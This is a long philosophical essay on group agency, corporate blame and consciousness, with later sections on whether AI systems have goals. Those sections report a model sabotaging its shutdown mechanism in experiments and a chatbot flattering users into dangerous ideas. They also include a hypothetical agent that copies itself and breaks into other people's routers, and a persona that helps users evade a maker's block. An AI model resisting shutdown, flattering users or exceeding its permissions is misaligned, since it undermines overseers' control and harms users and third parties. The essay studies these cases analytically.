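| A new threat | Versions that happen to survive it spread afterwards | Some fans prepare, often duplicating or undoing each other's work | Preparations fit together and change when one part fails |
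| Two clashing versions | Both last while people like them | Each fan keeps a favourite | The clash leads to a revision that others take up |
| The leading fans leave | Popular versions go on spreading | Their projects stop or change direction | New people continue the same projects |

Suppose the main website for Miku's songs announces that it will close in six months. If fans copy songs without planning, the songs that people happened to have posted elsewhere will survive. Many others will vanish because nobody had copied them, though the catalogue may look afterwards as if it had been moved to safety. If fans each plan separately, we would expect 50 archives of a popular song like "Melt" and none of the obscure songs.

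It would be much more impressive if the obscure songs survived too, because fans had covered each other's gaps, noticed when an archive failed and replaced people who dropped out. If a committee arranged this, we have found an ordinary group agent. If there is no committee, but the fans' work stays coordinated through several threats and a complete change of people, Kulveit's idea of an agent spread over many minds becomes a serious explanation. That agent's goal would be to preserve the songs, so it still wouldn't be the girl who wants someone to delete her.

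AI personas make the test harder to apply, because a chatbot can produce a plan in any single conversation. For example, a persona called Vesper might have a prompt that ends by asking users to post the prompt online. Prompts with that line will spread further than those without it, as chain letters did, so Vesper's spread doesn't show that Vesper wants to spread. Researchers could start by removing the line. If new copies of Vesper then stop asking users to share them, the line explains the behaviour.

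Suppose the copies keep asking, and help users reword the prompt when the chatbot's maker blocks it. This would suggest something more than a chain letter, but each copy might be solving the same problem separately. The researchers could then let some copies see what others had tried and keep the rest isolated. If the isolated copies do just as well, there is no reason to suppose that a larger agent exists. If the connected copies do much better, because they build on each other's failures and stop using tricks that would expose the rest, they start to look like one agent. The researchers would still have to check that no user was coordinating them.

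## What agency implies about blame and feeling

Even if a group is an agent, we must still ask whether it can deserve blame for what it does and whether it feels anything. Most people have opinions about both questions without having studied philosophy, and researchers have tried to find out what they think.

### What people say about companies

In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz gave people ten sentences about an imaginary company, Acme Corporation, and asked them to rate each one from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five were about what Acme believed, intended, wanted, knew or had decided, and five were about experiences, such as great joy or excruciating pain. Sytsma and Machery's *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* reports average scores of 5.2 to 6.6 for the first group and 2.1 to 4.7 for the second. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people think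 a company can have goals but can't feel anything.

Sytsma and Machery repeated this study with 51 students in Pittsburgh and found a similar pattern. "Acme Corporation intends to release a new product this January" scored 6.5, and "Acme Corporation is feeling excruciating pain" scored 1.6. In unpublished work, Michael Bruno, Bryce Huebner and Hagop Sarkissian found the pattern in Hong Kong too, though people there distinguished less sharply between groups and individuals than Americans did. Knobe reports research in which people ascribed the same pattern of mental states to Google and God.

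It is less clear that people were thinking about consciousness. Sytsma and Machery asked another 22 students about Acme's behaviour. Suing a rival scored 6.2, eating a burrito 1.2 and having insomnia 2.0. "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" had scored 1.9, so people may find a depressed company odd simply because companies don't behave as depressed people do, for example by losing sleep. Knobe and Prinz had also asked whether a chair that a sorceress had given a mind could feel happy or sad. The chair scored 5.6 and Acme 1.8, so people don't think something needs a human body to have feelings. But the chair makes requests and complains when people get them wrong, so it behaves much more like a person than Acme does.

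Knobe and Prinz tried to isolate feeling by changing the wording. "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" scored far higher than "Acme Corp. is feeling upset". Sytsma and Machery noticed that only the higher-scoring sentence mentioned what Acme was upset about, so they moved that detail to the "feeling" sentence. The table combines the two experiments.

| Sentence about Acme | Without "feeling" | With "feeling" |
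|---|---|---|
| Upset about the court's ruling | 5.3 (Knobe and Prinz) | 3.9 (Sytsma and Machery) |
| Upset | 3.0 (Sytsma and Machery) | 1.9 (Knobe and Prinz) |
| Regret about its recent decision | 6.1 (Knobe and Prinz) | 3.9 (Sytsma and Machery) |
| Regret | 3.2 (Sytsma and Machery) | 2.8 (Knobe and Prinz) |

Sytsma and Machery found two differences in the opposite direction from Knobe and Prinz's, though neither was statistically significant at the usual threshold. Across the experiments, mentioning the ruling or the decision raises the score by 1.1 to 2.9 points, and adding "feeling" lowers it by 0.4 to 2.2. Both seem to matter, but this comparison is rough because different people took part in each experiment. "Acme Corporation regrets" also sounds incomplete, so its low score may have nothing to do with people's views about minds.

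In a further test, 48 students read a stockbroker's speech that defined depression as a drop in activity that gives time to reflect on mistakes. The speech also described how Acme's departments paused their projects when cash ran low. "Acme Corporation is depressed" scored 4.1 and "Acme Corporation is feeling depressed" scored 4.0. Adding "feeling" made no difference here, although scores so close to the middle may only mean that the students didn't accept the broker's definition.

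*The Group Knobe Effect* (Michael and Szigeti, 2019) presents evidence that people intuitively attribute both agency and responsibility to groups. Jenkins and colleagues (2014) found that statements about what groups think engage brain regions that people also use to think about individuals' minds. Waytz and Young (2012) found that the more of a mind people saw in a group, the less of one they saw in its members. Rai and Diermeier (2015) found that people feel anger at companies that do wrong but little sympathy for companies that are wronged.

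These judgments are weak evidence that any group is an agent. Participants knew almost nothing about Acme except its name, so they couldn't have checked whether anything in it represents the world or sets goals. A sentence such as "the bond market is nervous" can also sound natural without being literally true. The brain responses may show only that we use the same mental habits to think about people and groups. People's reluctance to say that Acme feels pain is equally weak evidence that companies feel nothing.

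### What a group needs before we can blame it

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company's safety procedures were terrible, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List, who takes the example from Pettit, calls this a responsibility gap, because the individuals' shares of responsibility add up to less than we would have assigned to one person who had done the same thing.

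A responsibility gap can't by itself make the company responsible, just as it can't make the hurricane responsible. The company also has to meet List's three conditions, which concern moral judgment, information and control.

We can apply these conditions to Larkfield, the broadband firm that kept charging for returned routers. A short monthly meeting would have been enough to connect the three reports from its departments, so Larkfield had reasonable access to the information even before the auditor arrived. It also had control, because it could fix its billing software within a week.

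Whether Larkfield can judge its choices as right or wrong depends on how it is organised. Many companies have compliance departments and ethics committees that are supposed to do this. Pettit calls an agent "conversable" if we can challenge what it does by giving it reasons. Suppose a customer complains that charging people for equipment they no longer have is unfair. If the complaint can lead Larkfield to change its billing, or to explain why it thinks the charge is fair, Larkfield is conversable. It isn't conversable if the employee on the phone agrees but has no way to pass the argument on, even though the employee is.

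One could object that a company responds to reasons only because the people in it do. List replies that what matters is whether the company responds, not how. This seems right, because a firm full of thoughtful people can still be unable to act on what they think.

These conditions might tempt a company to avoid blame by never setting up a way to judge whether its conduct is wrong. List therefore proposes that regulators allow powerful organisations to operate where the stakes are high only if they have procedures that make them fit to be held responsible. Regulators could also require these organisations to have enough money or insurance to pay fines and compensation.

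A group's responsibility can outlast its members' involvement. List gives the example of Exxon, which made accurate predictions about the climate in the 1970s and 1980s and then spent decades disparaging climate science to protect its business. Many of the managers and employees have since left, but intuitively this doesn't clear the company. A new employee who had no part in it has no reason to feel guilty, though the company may still need to make amends.

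### Could a company have done otherwise?

We usually excuse people for things they couldn't help, so a responsible company seems to need some kind of free will. Ish Haji argues that groups face an "uphill battle" to count as the ultimate originators of what they do. Kendy Hess describes the worry as the idea that companies are puppets of outside forces. She defends their free will, arguing that a company acts freely when it acts from its own commitments and can respond to reasons.

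Hess's reply should satisfy many compatibilists, who think we can be free even if earlier events fix everything we do, but it is less likely to satisfy libertarians about free will, who hold that a free agent must have been able to do something else. List argues in *Do group agents have free will?* (2023) that groups can meet this demand too. On his account, an agent with free will must have intentions, sometimes have more than one option really open to it, and act because of its intentions.

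Suppose Larkfield is deciding whether to expand into Ireland, and its plans, budget and policies don't yet rule out either choice. Suppose also that the exact state of everyone in the company already fixes how each of them will argue and vote. List thinks Larkfield could still have a choice, because whether an option is open to a company depends on the state of the company, not on the detailed states of the people in it. Larkfield's being undecided fits many different states of its staff. In some, the finance director has slept badly and will oppose the plan, and in others she has slept well and will support it. Although each detailed state leads to only one result, Larkfield's being undecided is compatible with both.

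One objection is that this openness only reflects how little we have said about the staff. If all we know about a tossed coin is that it is in the air, it could land either way, but it has no free will. List's account excludes the coin because it has no intentions. A libertarian may still feel that a choice which disappears once we look closely enough was never a real choice. But List's argument about companies is the one he uses to explain how a person could have a choice even if physics determined what their brain would do, so anyone who rejects it for companies can't rely on it for people either. He also sees no good reason to think that the members' behaviour is predetermined, since they make choices of their own.

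Under List's test, an intention controls an act if the act would not have happened without the intention, and would still have happened with the same intention in slightly different circumstances.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla's company has grown to nine employees, and three of them reject each of the three reasons for buying the guard. Every reason passes by six votes to three, so under the premise-based procedure the company decides to buy it. If one supporter of a reason had voted against it, the reason would still have passed by five to four, and the company would still have bought the guard. If the company hadn't decided to buy it, nobody would have ordered one. So the purchase depended on the company's decision but not on any single vote.

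The company has only three employees and each reason passes by two votes to one, so a single changed vote could reverse the decision. List allows for this because an individual's vote and the company's decision can both make a difference. The puppet firm run by a rich aunt still has no free will, because the intentions behind its acts are hers.

List accepts that no company controls all of the history that shaped it, since its founders chose its first policies. But people don't have that control either, since their parents shaped their character. List also thinks that free will isn't enough for responsibility, since even chimpanzees may have a basic form of it.

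### Is it pointless to blame something that feels nothing?

In his review of List and Pettit's *Group Agents*, O'Madagain (2012) objects that groups with minds but no consciousness would be zombies. He asks what it could mean to say that something desires an outcome if it has no feelings about it. He is arguing against the idea that groups are persons with desires of their own, but his argument would also threaten the case for blaming groups, because something without goals isn't an intentional agent.

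O'Madagain also finds a gap in List and Pettit's argument. They show that the preference attributed to a group isn't the same as its members' preferences, but it doesn't follow that the group really has a preference. A group of things that have preferences need not have preferences itself, just as a pile of chairs isn't a chair. Nor is it enough that talking this way is convenient, since we can say that the ghosts in the video game *Pac-Man* want to catch the player without concluding that they really do.

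He is right that a combination of desires need not be a desire. But List can reply that a company's goal counts as a goal because it guides the budget, survives changes of staff and leads people to try something else when a plan fails. The bin robot's goal played a similar role, though the robot felt nothing.

Someone can accept this reply and still worry about blame. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä (2019), for example, argue that neither robots nor collective agents can be morally responsible. When we blame a friend for breaking a promise, we usually hope she will feel bad about it. Larkfield can publish an apology, but the only remorse behind it may be that of the people who wrote it.

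How much it matters that a company can't suffer depends on why we blame it. If we want the wrongdoer to suffer, blaming Larkfield can't work as blaming a friend can, because only its staff, owners and customers can suffer. But we also blame people to make them admit what they did, compensate the victims and behave better in future. Larkfield can do all of this, and we can check whether it has. If it apologises, refunds the customers and starts comparing its departments' reports, the blame has achieved something. If it apologises but leaves the billing software alone, we have good reason to go on blaming it.

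List argues that holding a company responsible doesn't excuse anyone who knowingly and willingly carried out the act, authorised it, or designed the organisation that did it. The Larkfield director who switched off the nightly check authorised the overcharging that followed, so he remains responsible. Whoever wrote the script that told staff to close complaints without reporting the fault may share responsibility for a badly designed procedure. The engineer who reported the database problem isn't responsible on any of these grounds.

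The director's share of the blame also needn't shrink because Larkfield has one, just as a burglar is no less guilty for having an accomplice. But Waytz and Young's trade-off gives reason to take the worry seriously, because people who see more of a mind in a company may attend less to the minds of its managers. Investigators could guard against this by establishing what each manager knew and did before they decide what to say about the company. A reviewer of List's paper suggested strict rules to bar individuals found guilty of bad conduct from their profession, so that they couldn't move on to another job while the company pays a fine.

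### Could a country be conscious?

So far we have assumed that groups feel nothing. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2015) has argued that if everything, including the mind, is physical (a view called materialism), then the United States is probably conscious.

The idea that the United States is conscious is harder to dismiss than it sounds. Many materialists think a brain is conscious because of how its cells exchange signals and work together. The people of the United States also exchange signals, and together they gather information, remember it and respond to threats. A materialist who thinks the brain is conscious but the country isn't therefore has to explain the difference.

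The philosopher Ned Block imagined a population of billions in which each person simulates one neuron, and something like the internet connects them as the neurons in a brain are connected. If only the pattern of activity matters for experience, the population as a whole should have experiences of its own, beyond those of its members.

List argues that agency can run on social hardware, but he doesn't think the same follows for consciousness. He says agency is a matter of how something functions, which we can study from outside, while consciousness is a matter of what it is like to be that thing. He also thinks neuroscience gives good reason to deny that existing groups are conscious. On the evidence he cites, consciousness occurs only in systems that integrate a huge amount of information through fast, dense feedback, as a mammal's cortex does, and companies have nothing like this.

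The same point seems to apply to the United States. Americans send each other a lot of information, but most of it, such as a phone call between two sisters in Ohio, affects only a few people. List relies partly on integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how far a system's parts form a unified whole. On this theory, when one system contains another, only the more integrated one can be conscious. Since a person is much more integrated than a country, the people would be conscious and the country wouldn't.

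This is the strongest reason to reject the conclusion, but it depends on theories that scientists still dispute. O'Madagain offers one that doesn't. An experience has to belong to some subject, and we have no evidence that the members of a group share each other's experiences or that a further subject appears when they form a group. When we call a group happy, we mean that its members are. However, neurons don't share each other's experiences either, and billions of them still produce a conscious person. O'Madagain admits that a sufficiently complex group might produce a consciousness of its own, but doesn't think this happens in groups like book clubs.

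One could also avoid the conclusion by giving up materialism, or by deciding that the conclusion is so absurd that some step towards it must be wrong. It would be better to identify the faulty step, because most of us have never considered what a conscious country would be like, so our sense of absurdity may be a poor guide. On present evidence, it seems very unlikely that any country or company is conscious, but a materialist can't rule it out just because the parts are people.

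### Blameworthy, but with no welfare to protect

If companies aren't conscious, some of them may deserve blame although nothing can be good or bad for them in the way it is for us. This sounds odd because ordinary adults are both responsible for what they do and capable of suffering. But the two already come apart in other cases:

| | Can it deserve blame? | Should we care about it for its own sake? |
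|---|---|---|
| An adult human | Yes | Yes |
| A newborn baby | No | Yes |
| A dog | No | Yes |
| A well-organised company | Yes | No |
| A hurricane | No | No |

None of List's conditions for responsibility requires experience. A well-organised company may be able to judge right from wrong even though it can't feel pain. But List thinks something must be conscious, or at least have the potential to be, to matter for its own sake. A newborn baby can feel pain, although it can't yet judge right from wrong.

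O'Madagain mentions a different view of happiness, which he traces to Aristotle, where happiness depends on how well someone is living and not on what they feel. In that sense, we could say a company is flourishing when it has loyal customers and does its work well. But a virus can also flourish, and we don't owe it help. We would need a further reason to protect a company's success for its own sake, and not just for its effects on people and animals.

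Suppose a court is considering whether to close Larkfield for good. It should consider the employees who would lose their jobs, the customers their connections and the investors their savings. It should also consider whether Larkfield deserves the penalty. But there is no further harm to Larkfield itself for the court to count.

A company can still have rights. If a supplier takes Larkfield's money and doesn't deliver the routers, Larkfield should be able to sue. List calls rights like this derivative, because their justification is that they serve beings who matter for their own sake. He thinks companies should have such rights only when this promotes the interests of people, and perhaps of other living creatures.

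O'Madagain worries that company rights won't stay within these limits once we call companies persons. He points to *Citizens United*, the 2010 case in which the United States Supreme Court removed restrictions on corporate spending on political advertising. He argues that corporate money could make private citizens' contributions nearly worthless. If companies could also vote, someone could outvote the public by registering enough of them. List and Pettit proposed limiting companies' rights because companies have great power and wealth, live long and are free from anxiety. O'Madagain replies that some humans have these advantages too, and we don't give them fewer rights.

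O'Madagain would make consciousness a condition of being a person, so companies wouldn't qualify. List reaches a similar result in his later work by letting companies be legal persons but denying that they matter for their own sake. O'Madagain's version is simpler, while List's makes it easier to explain why Larkfield can own a van and sign a lease. On both views, a law that gives companies a right to spend money on elections has to be justified by what it does for people.

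## Which part of an AI system could have goals

Like companies, AI systems may be agents that people have built and that lack feelings. List points out that group agents and AI systems raise many of the same problems, since both could pursue their own goals without being individual humans. He suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence. On this view, a firm is an AI system that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics.

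This sounds less strange given that a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines AI as the study of agents that take in information from their environment and act. Ana, Ben and Carla's company does that when it collects their votes, applies its rule and orders the guard. The logician Rohit Parikh coined the term "social software" for voting systems and other procedures that work like computations carried out by people. List adds that a firm and an AI system both have to combine information from several sources, keep their judgments consistent as a whole, and revise them when new information comes in. So we can try the same checks on both.

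List also compares Dennett's intentional stance with the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine does well if an observer can't tell its written answers from a person's. He expects anything that passes one test to do well on the other. That expectation seems less reliable for chatbots, because they learn from text that people wrote and would probably sound like people with goals whether or not they had any. Trying to predict what a system will do next week with a task and some money is a better test than chatting with it.

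### Parts that don't understand the whole

Carla knows what the company is for, can object to buying the guard, and could refuse to place the order. A language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict how a text will continue. Its parts are billions of numbers, which can do none of these things. Pettit thinks people sustain a group agent only if they play their parts knowingly, so one might conclude that a program can't be an agent in the same way.

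None of List's three conditions for agency is about a system's parts, so the parts don't have to understand its aims, just as brain cells don't understand a person's. A related worry is that a firm can respond to moral arguments only because its members can, and a program has no members to give it this ability. List replies that a program would need a different mechanism, but in 2021 he didn't claim that any existing system had one.

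The difference matters more when we want to check or stop a system. If a firm's minutes are unclear, an investigator can ask the finance director what the plan was. The director might also resign or call the police instead of helping to defraud customers. A language model lacks these safeguards because none of the numbers in it can explain a plan or refuse to take part.

Spiegel can redescribe a firm as individuals who have synchronised their intentions, because everything a firm judges depends on what its members do. A sceptic cannot redescribe an AI system this way, because it has no such members. Its designers shape it without being parts of it, much as parents shape a child. The sceptic could instead argue that the goals are really the user's or the designer's, as with the rich aunt and her puppet firm, or that describing the system's mechanism explains everything it does at least as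 well as attributing goals to it does.

### Four candidates in one travel assistant

Suppose a travel company offers an assistant called Juno, which runs on a language model. "Juno wants to find me a cheap holiday" could be about at least four different things:

| Candidate | In this case | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | The file of numbers that training produced, which many other assistants also use | Deleting every copy of the file |
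| One running copy | The model at work on one customer's conversation | Closing the conversation |
| The character | Juno, who is cheerful and loves trains | Rewriting the instructions that describe her |
| The whole system | The model together with its saved notes and booking tools | Losing the notes and tools, but not necessarily replacing the model |

A trained model does nothing while it sits in a file, so it can't meet List's third condition by itself. It may still have tendencies that show up whenever somebody runs it. A running copy can keep track of a task and work to finish it, but may last only a few minutes. The character exists in what the system writes, as Hatsune Miku exists in her songs.

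The whole system looks most like a firm. Suppose Priya, a customer, asks Juno to keep her holiday under £500, and the system saves this in its notes. A month later, after the travel company has switched to a newer model, a new copy reads the notes, turns down a £620 flight and looks for a train. The aim has survived the change of model, as the painting firm's interest in school contracts might survive its founders. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, also thinks the agent would be the whole system, not the computer it runs on, just as we say that a person, not their brain, chooses.

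Other aims might belong to the trained model. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*, mention a version of ChatGPT that was rewarded in training for responses that users liked and became so flattering that it encouraged some users' dangerous ideas. This happened in many separate conversations, so the cause was not in any one running copy. It is harder to tell whether the model had a goal of pleasing users or just a habit of flattering them. If flattery annoyed a user and the model found another way to please them, that would be evidence of a goal.

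### How many AIs broke into the network?

Arbel and colleagues use a story set in 2030 to show why the choice of candidate matters. A man lets an AI assistant, Claude 6.1-Agent, speed up his home internet. It makes 17 copies of itself, consults a model from another company and sends out some small, cheap models to examine nearby routers, which share data with an outside mapping service. Three months later, FBI agents arrive. His network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's, because some AI guessed that the routers still had their default passwords.

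The records show that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the route. Nobody admits to running it, and the small models no longer exist. If the agent is the trained model, all the Claudes in the house were one agent, but if it is the running copy, there were 18 agents, and 17 of them may have done nothing wrong.

To hold a human responsible for something an AI did, investigators need to connect the act to whoever was using or supplying the AI. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity. They think the law will also need "thick" identity, which means sorting AIs into separate agents with stable goals, so that penalties can influence the AIs themselves. Their reason is that users can't foresee or supervise every decision they delegate.

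A thought experiment about identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrates why we can't count agents by counting bodies or copies of a program. Anna gets the blame for whatever either twin does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is equally happy when either of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess and let Betty carry on. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

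Two copies of the same model can have conflicting goals. In another of their examples, one copy is told to book a customer a flight to Istanbul and another is told to book one to Copenhagen. Both copies might be satisfied as long as the customer gets a flight, or each might cancel the other's booking. We can't tell which from the fact that the same file produced both.

AI companies already face the question of which part of a system could have goals. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the files of its old models, partly because models might behave unsafely to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that preservation can reassure a system only if what is preserved shares that system's goals. A running copy that cared only about finishing today's conversation would have no reason to care whether its model's file was preserved.

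### A company for AIs to run

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal person, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which identifiable people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and a public registry would record its owners.

An AI manager would get a secret digital key, and an act would count as the A-corp's only if it was signed with that key or with a permission derived from it. In the network story, the manager could let one copy view the settings without changing them and let another spend up to $100. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the signatures back to the manager's key, then to the A-corp and its owners. Banks and websites already use this kind of technology. It would help less with the break-in itself, because logging in to a router with a default password doesn't require a signature. Arbel and colleagues accept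 that voluntary use wouldn't be enough, and want the law eventually to require AIs to act through A-corps in public dealings.

They also claim that A-corps would solve the harder problem of sorting AIs into agents. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, so a manager that controls these resources should share its key only with AIs that have the same goals. If it misjudges an AI, the two will race to spend the money on their separate projects, and the A-corp will go bankrupt. The A-corps that survive should be those that act consistently.

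The main weakness of this argument is that it assumes the managers already have goals. A manager will guard its key carefully only if it has a stable goal that losing the money would frustrate. If a running copy's goals change with the wording of its last instruction, a fine may not deter it.

Bankruptcy can't fill this gap, because it only removes A-corps that lose money, and an A-corp could make money without having goals. It could run a vending machine for years from a fixed list of instructions, like the office whose staff look everything up in a binder. It would stay solvent without weighing anything up, and the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't change what it did. The registry would be very useful for identifying whom to sue, but we would still have to find out whether a given A-corp was an agent.

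Even a manager with clear goals might not respond to penalties as we would like. Suppose an A-corp owns $10,000 and can earn $2,000 from a shortcut that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of damage. The average harm to other people is $10,000, five times the profit. But the A-corp would have only $12,000 to lose, so the risk costs it an average of $120. Arbel and colleagues would let courts pursue an A-corp's owners if the A-corp has too little money to cover the harm it might do. That could work, though it means relying on human beings again.

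### Are a model's preferences stable?

Whether penalties would work depends partly on whether the system passes the consistency check. One way to apply the check is to ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and see whether its choices form a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) and found that the preferences of current language models were surprisingly coherent, and more so in larger models.

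A study like this needs enough options, because random answers can look consistent when there are only a few. If a model compares every option with every other one and chooses at random each time, the chance that its answers contain no cycle falls quickly:

| Options | Comparisons | Chance that random answers form a consistent ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 12% |
| 7 | 21 | 0.24% |

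With seven options, luck is unlikely to produce a perfectly consistent ranking. But a model could also produce one by always choosing whichever option came first in the question. If the researchers had listed the options alphabetically, the model would seem to prefer Athens to Berlin, Berlin to Cairo and Athens to Cairo. Asking again in the reverse order would reverse the ranking. As with the prices in the Iowa election market, the consistency may come from something other than a single agent's preferences.

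In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether leading models have stable cultural preferences and found that the answers varied a lot with how they presented the questions. This is compatible with the finding that models have coherent preferences, because a model could give one coherent ranking in one format and a different one in another. But inferring a model's goals from a single questionnaire is risky, so researchers have to vary the wording and format.

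A model's actions can also change with the wording of its prompt. Arbel and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research that tested whether models would interfere with their own shutdown. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers changed the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down", o3 resisted less, though the other models they tested showed no such effect. Telling models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again increased resistance in every model that had already resisted.

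Arbel and colleagues suggest that some of these models care about their copies. That is possible, but one of the two wording changes is more informative than the other. Telling a model that there is only one copy gives it new information, which could lead even a perfectly consistent agent to act differently. Swapping "yourself" for "the machine" seems to leave the described event nearly the same, so a change in behaviour there is better evidence that the model lacks a settled aim. The model might also just have learned from human writing that people in stories fight for their lives when they hear such words.

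We also need to know which part of the system we are testing for consistency. If one copy of Juno's model says it prefers trains and another says it prefers planes, that counts against the trained model having a preference, but neither copy has contradicted itself. If the same copy changes its answer three times in one conversation without learning anything new, that copy probably has no preference. The whole system might be more consistent than the model or any single copy, because every copy could read the system's earlier answers in its notes.

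List considers the objection that language models have no stable beliefs because they answer different users differently. He cites Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), who argue that a system trained only to predict text might still form something like beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found parts of language models that reliably encoded where places are and when events happened, even when the prompts varied. This is good evidence that language models meet List's first condition, that an agent has states representing how things are. But a model could represent such facts without having any goals, so evidence about goals has to come from what the system keeps trying to do.

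### Playing a character

We would expect unstable preferences if a chatbot is playing a part. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed that we think of chatbots this way. A language model has learned the ways many sorts of people talk, and it produces what a particular character would plausibly say next. Their example was the game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot claims to have thought of an object and answers the user's questions about it. If the user regenerates the final reply, where the chatbot reveals the object, it may name a different one that also fits its earlier answers. It never had one object in mind, although each of its replies was something a person with an object in mind might have said.

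"Juno loves trains" could be false in the same way. Huge numbers of people supplied the material for Juno, as they did for Hatsune Miku. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) estimate that the text used to train the older model GPT-3 would fill about two million books, and they call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". They also think the user supplies part of the character, much as we can imagine an absent friend's side of a conversation.

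Miku's songwriters work separately and have no duty to agree with each other, whereas a single mechanism produces all of Juno's lines and takes the earlier conversation into account. It can therefore keep her story consistent and correct something she said ten minutes ago. It can also refuse a request, while Miku's software processes whatever lyrics the user types. These differences make the mechanism behind Juno a better candidate for agency than anything behind Miku, but they don't show that Juno herself is the agent.

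Role-played goals still matter. Unlike an actor who plays a thief and gives the purse back after the show, a system that plays a thief while it has access to a bank account may move real money. To predict how much, we need to know what its character wants.

We can test where an aim comes from by changing only the character. Suppose the travel company replaces cheerful Juno with a gruff clerk called Max, but keeps Priya's notes. If Max also turns down the £620 flight, the aim of staying under budget didn't belong to Juno. If he stops recommending trains, her love of trains was probably part of the character. Memory can also make a difference. If a system wrote down its object before a game of twenty questions and had to check the note before each answer, it really would have chosen an object.

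Critics usually warn users against anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in things that lack them. Barandiaran and Almendros add that training has already made the machine resemble a human, because it learns from human writing and then from human ratings of its answers. People's impression that someone is there is therefore weak evidence of agency, like survey answers about what a brand intends.

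### Does an agent have to keep itself alive?

Barandiaran and Almendros go further and deny that language models are agents. They think an agent must produce and maintain itself, have standards of success that arise from what it needs to survive, and be the source of its own actions. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It constantly rebuilds itself, sugar is good for it because of how it is built, and it steers itself towards more.

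They argue that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions completely, because people build and maintain it and its standards come from the scores that engineers use in training. They allow that it can partly meet the third if it has memory and tools, although it normally just responds to prompts.

Some of their evidence is getting old. They say a language model never notices a mistake unless somebody asks it to look for one. Arbel and colleagues describe a newer training method that rewards a model for reaching answers a computer can check. A model trained this way learns to abandon approaches that aren't working on its own. But this doesn't affect the main objection that nothing a chatbot does keeps it in existence.

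By this standard, the bin robot and Dennett's chess computer have no goals either. A firm meets it surprisingly well, because it earns the money that pays the people who keep it going, and it can go bankrupt. An A-corp that had to earn the money for its own computing would also partly meet it. So the conditions seem to track a real difference between systems, which is whether they have anything at stake in what they do. But a system may not need a stake to have goals. We can predict that the travel system will reject the £620 flight without asking whether its survival depends on doing so.

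List would start from that prediction, because he counts such successes as evidence of agency. The travel system also passes his test for whether a company's intentions control its acts. If Priya raises her limit to £700, the system books the flight. If the program runs on different chips but her limit stays the same, the system still turns the flight down. So her limit explains the decision better than a full description of what the chips did, although that description would also be true.

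Critics often say that an AI system is only a mechanism. List, following Dennett, answers that a person is made of about a hundred trillion cells and each of them is only a mechanism too. This seems right, but it only answers an objection and doesn't show that any particular system is an agent. List thinks we have good reason to treat many AI systems as agents, and we still have to check each one. Barandiaran and Almendros could also reply that staying under £500 is Priya's goal, and that the system has it only as-if. That reply would be convincing if the system just compared each price with a number. It would be much less convincing if the system dealt with a cancelled train, a rise in hotel prices and a change of model, and still got her a holiday for £480.

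### Permission for high-stakes use

AI systems can diagnose illnesses, trade shares and choose military targets. List would require autonomous systems in such high-stakes settings, like powerful organisations, to be fit to be held responsible or to have legal representatives who are. He wants to stop companies from escaping blame by saying that "the algorithm did it".

The first way to meet this condition is to build systems that can make moral judgments. A self-driving car might have to choose between hitting a child and swerving into the mirror of a parked car, and nobody can list every such situation in advance. Engineers could program moral rules into the car, which makes it easier to check but requires someone to write the rules down precisely. Or they could train it on thousands of traffic situations paired with the right response, which may copy human judgment better but is harder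 to verify beforehand. List also supports a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would record what a robot sensed and its internal state, like an aeroplane's flight recorder.

If nobody can make a system responsible in this way, List would accept strict liability as a substitute. The owners or operators would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if they had taken reasonable care.

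*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List's paper, objects to both options. Requiring AI to be moral could keep very useful systems off the market, because nobody knows how to build moral AI. A medical program might diagnose illnesses better than doctors while having no moral judgment, and regulators could test it and withdraw it if it became dangerous. Strict liability would make people pay for harms that, by List's description, they aren't fully responsible for. A company's directors have agreed to take on its legal responsibilities, but nobody in an AI system has a similar role. If the developer pays, that is ordinary corporate responsibility and needs no special principle for AI.

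Suppose doctors misdiagnose 50 patients in every 1,000 and a program misdiagnoses 30. Banning the program until it can reason morally would mean 20 more misdiagnoses per 1,000 patients. Strict liability could have nearly the same effect. If each misdiagnosis costs £100,000, the program's developer would owe £3 million per 1,000 patients. A hospital that relied on doctors would pay only when they had been negligent, perhaps £500,000 for five cases. The hospital would have a financial reason to choose doctors, the less accurate option.

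The objection therefore seems strong against requiring moral AI in medicine, but it is weaker against strict liability in general. Making a company pay for a harm doesn't have to mean blaming it, and companies can insure themselves and raise their prices. The comment's alternative is a no-fault insurance scheme, which would compensate injured patients without holding anyone liable. This would remove the bias against the program if it also covered patients whom doctors had misdiagnosed. But it would give developers little reason to reduce the 30 errors to 20 unless their contributions depended on how many errors their programs made.

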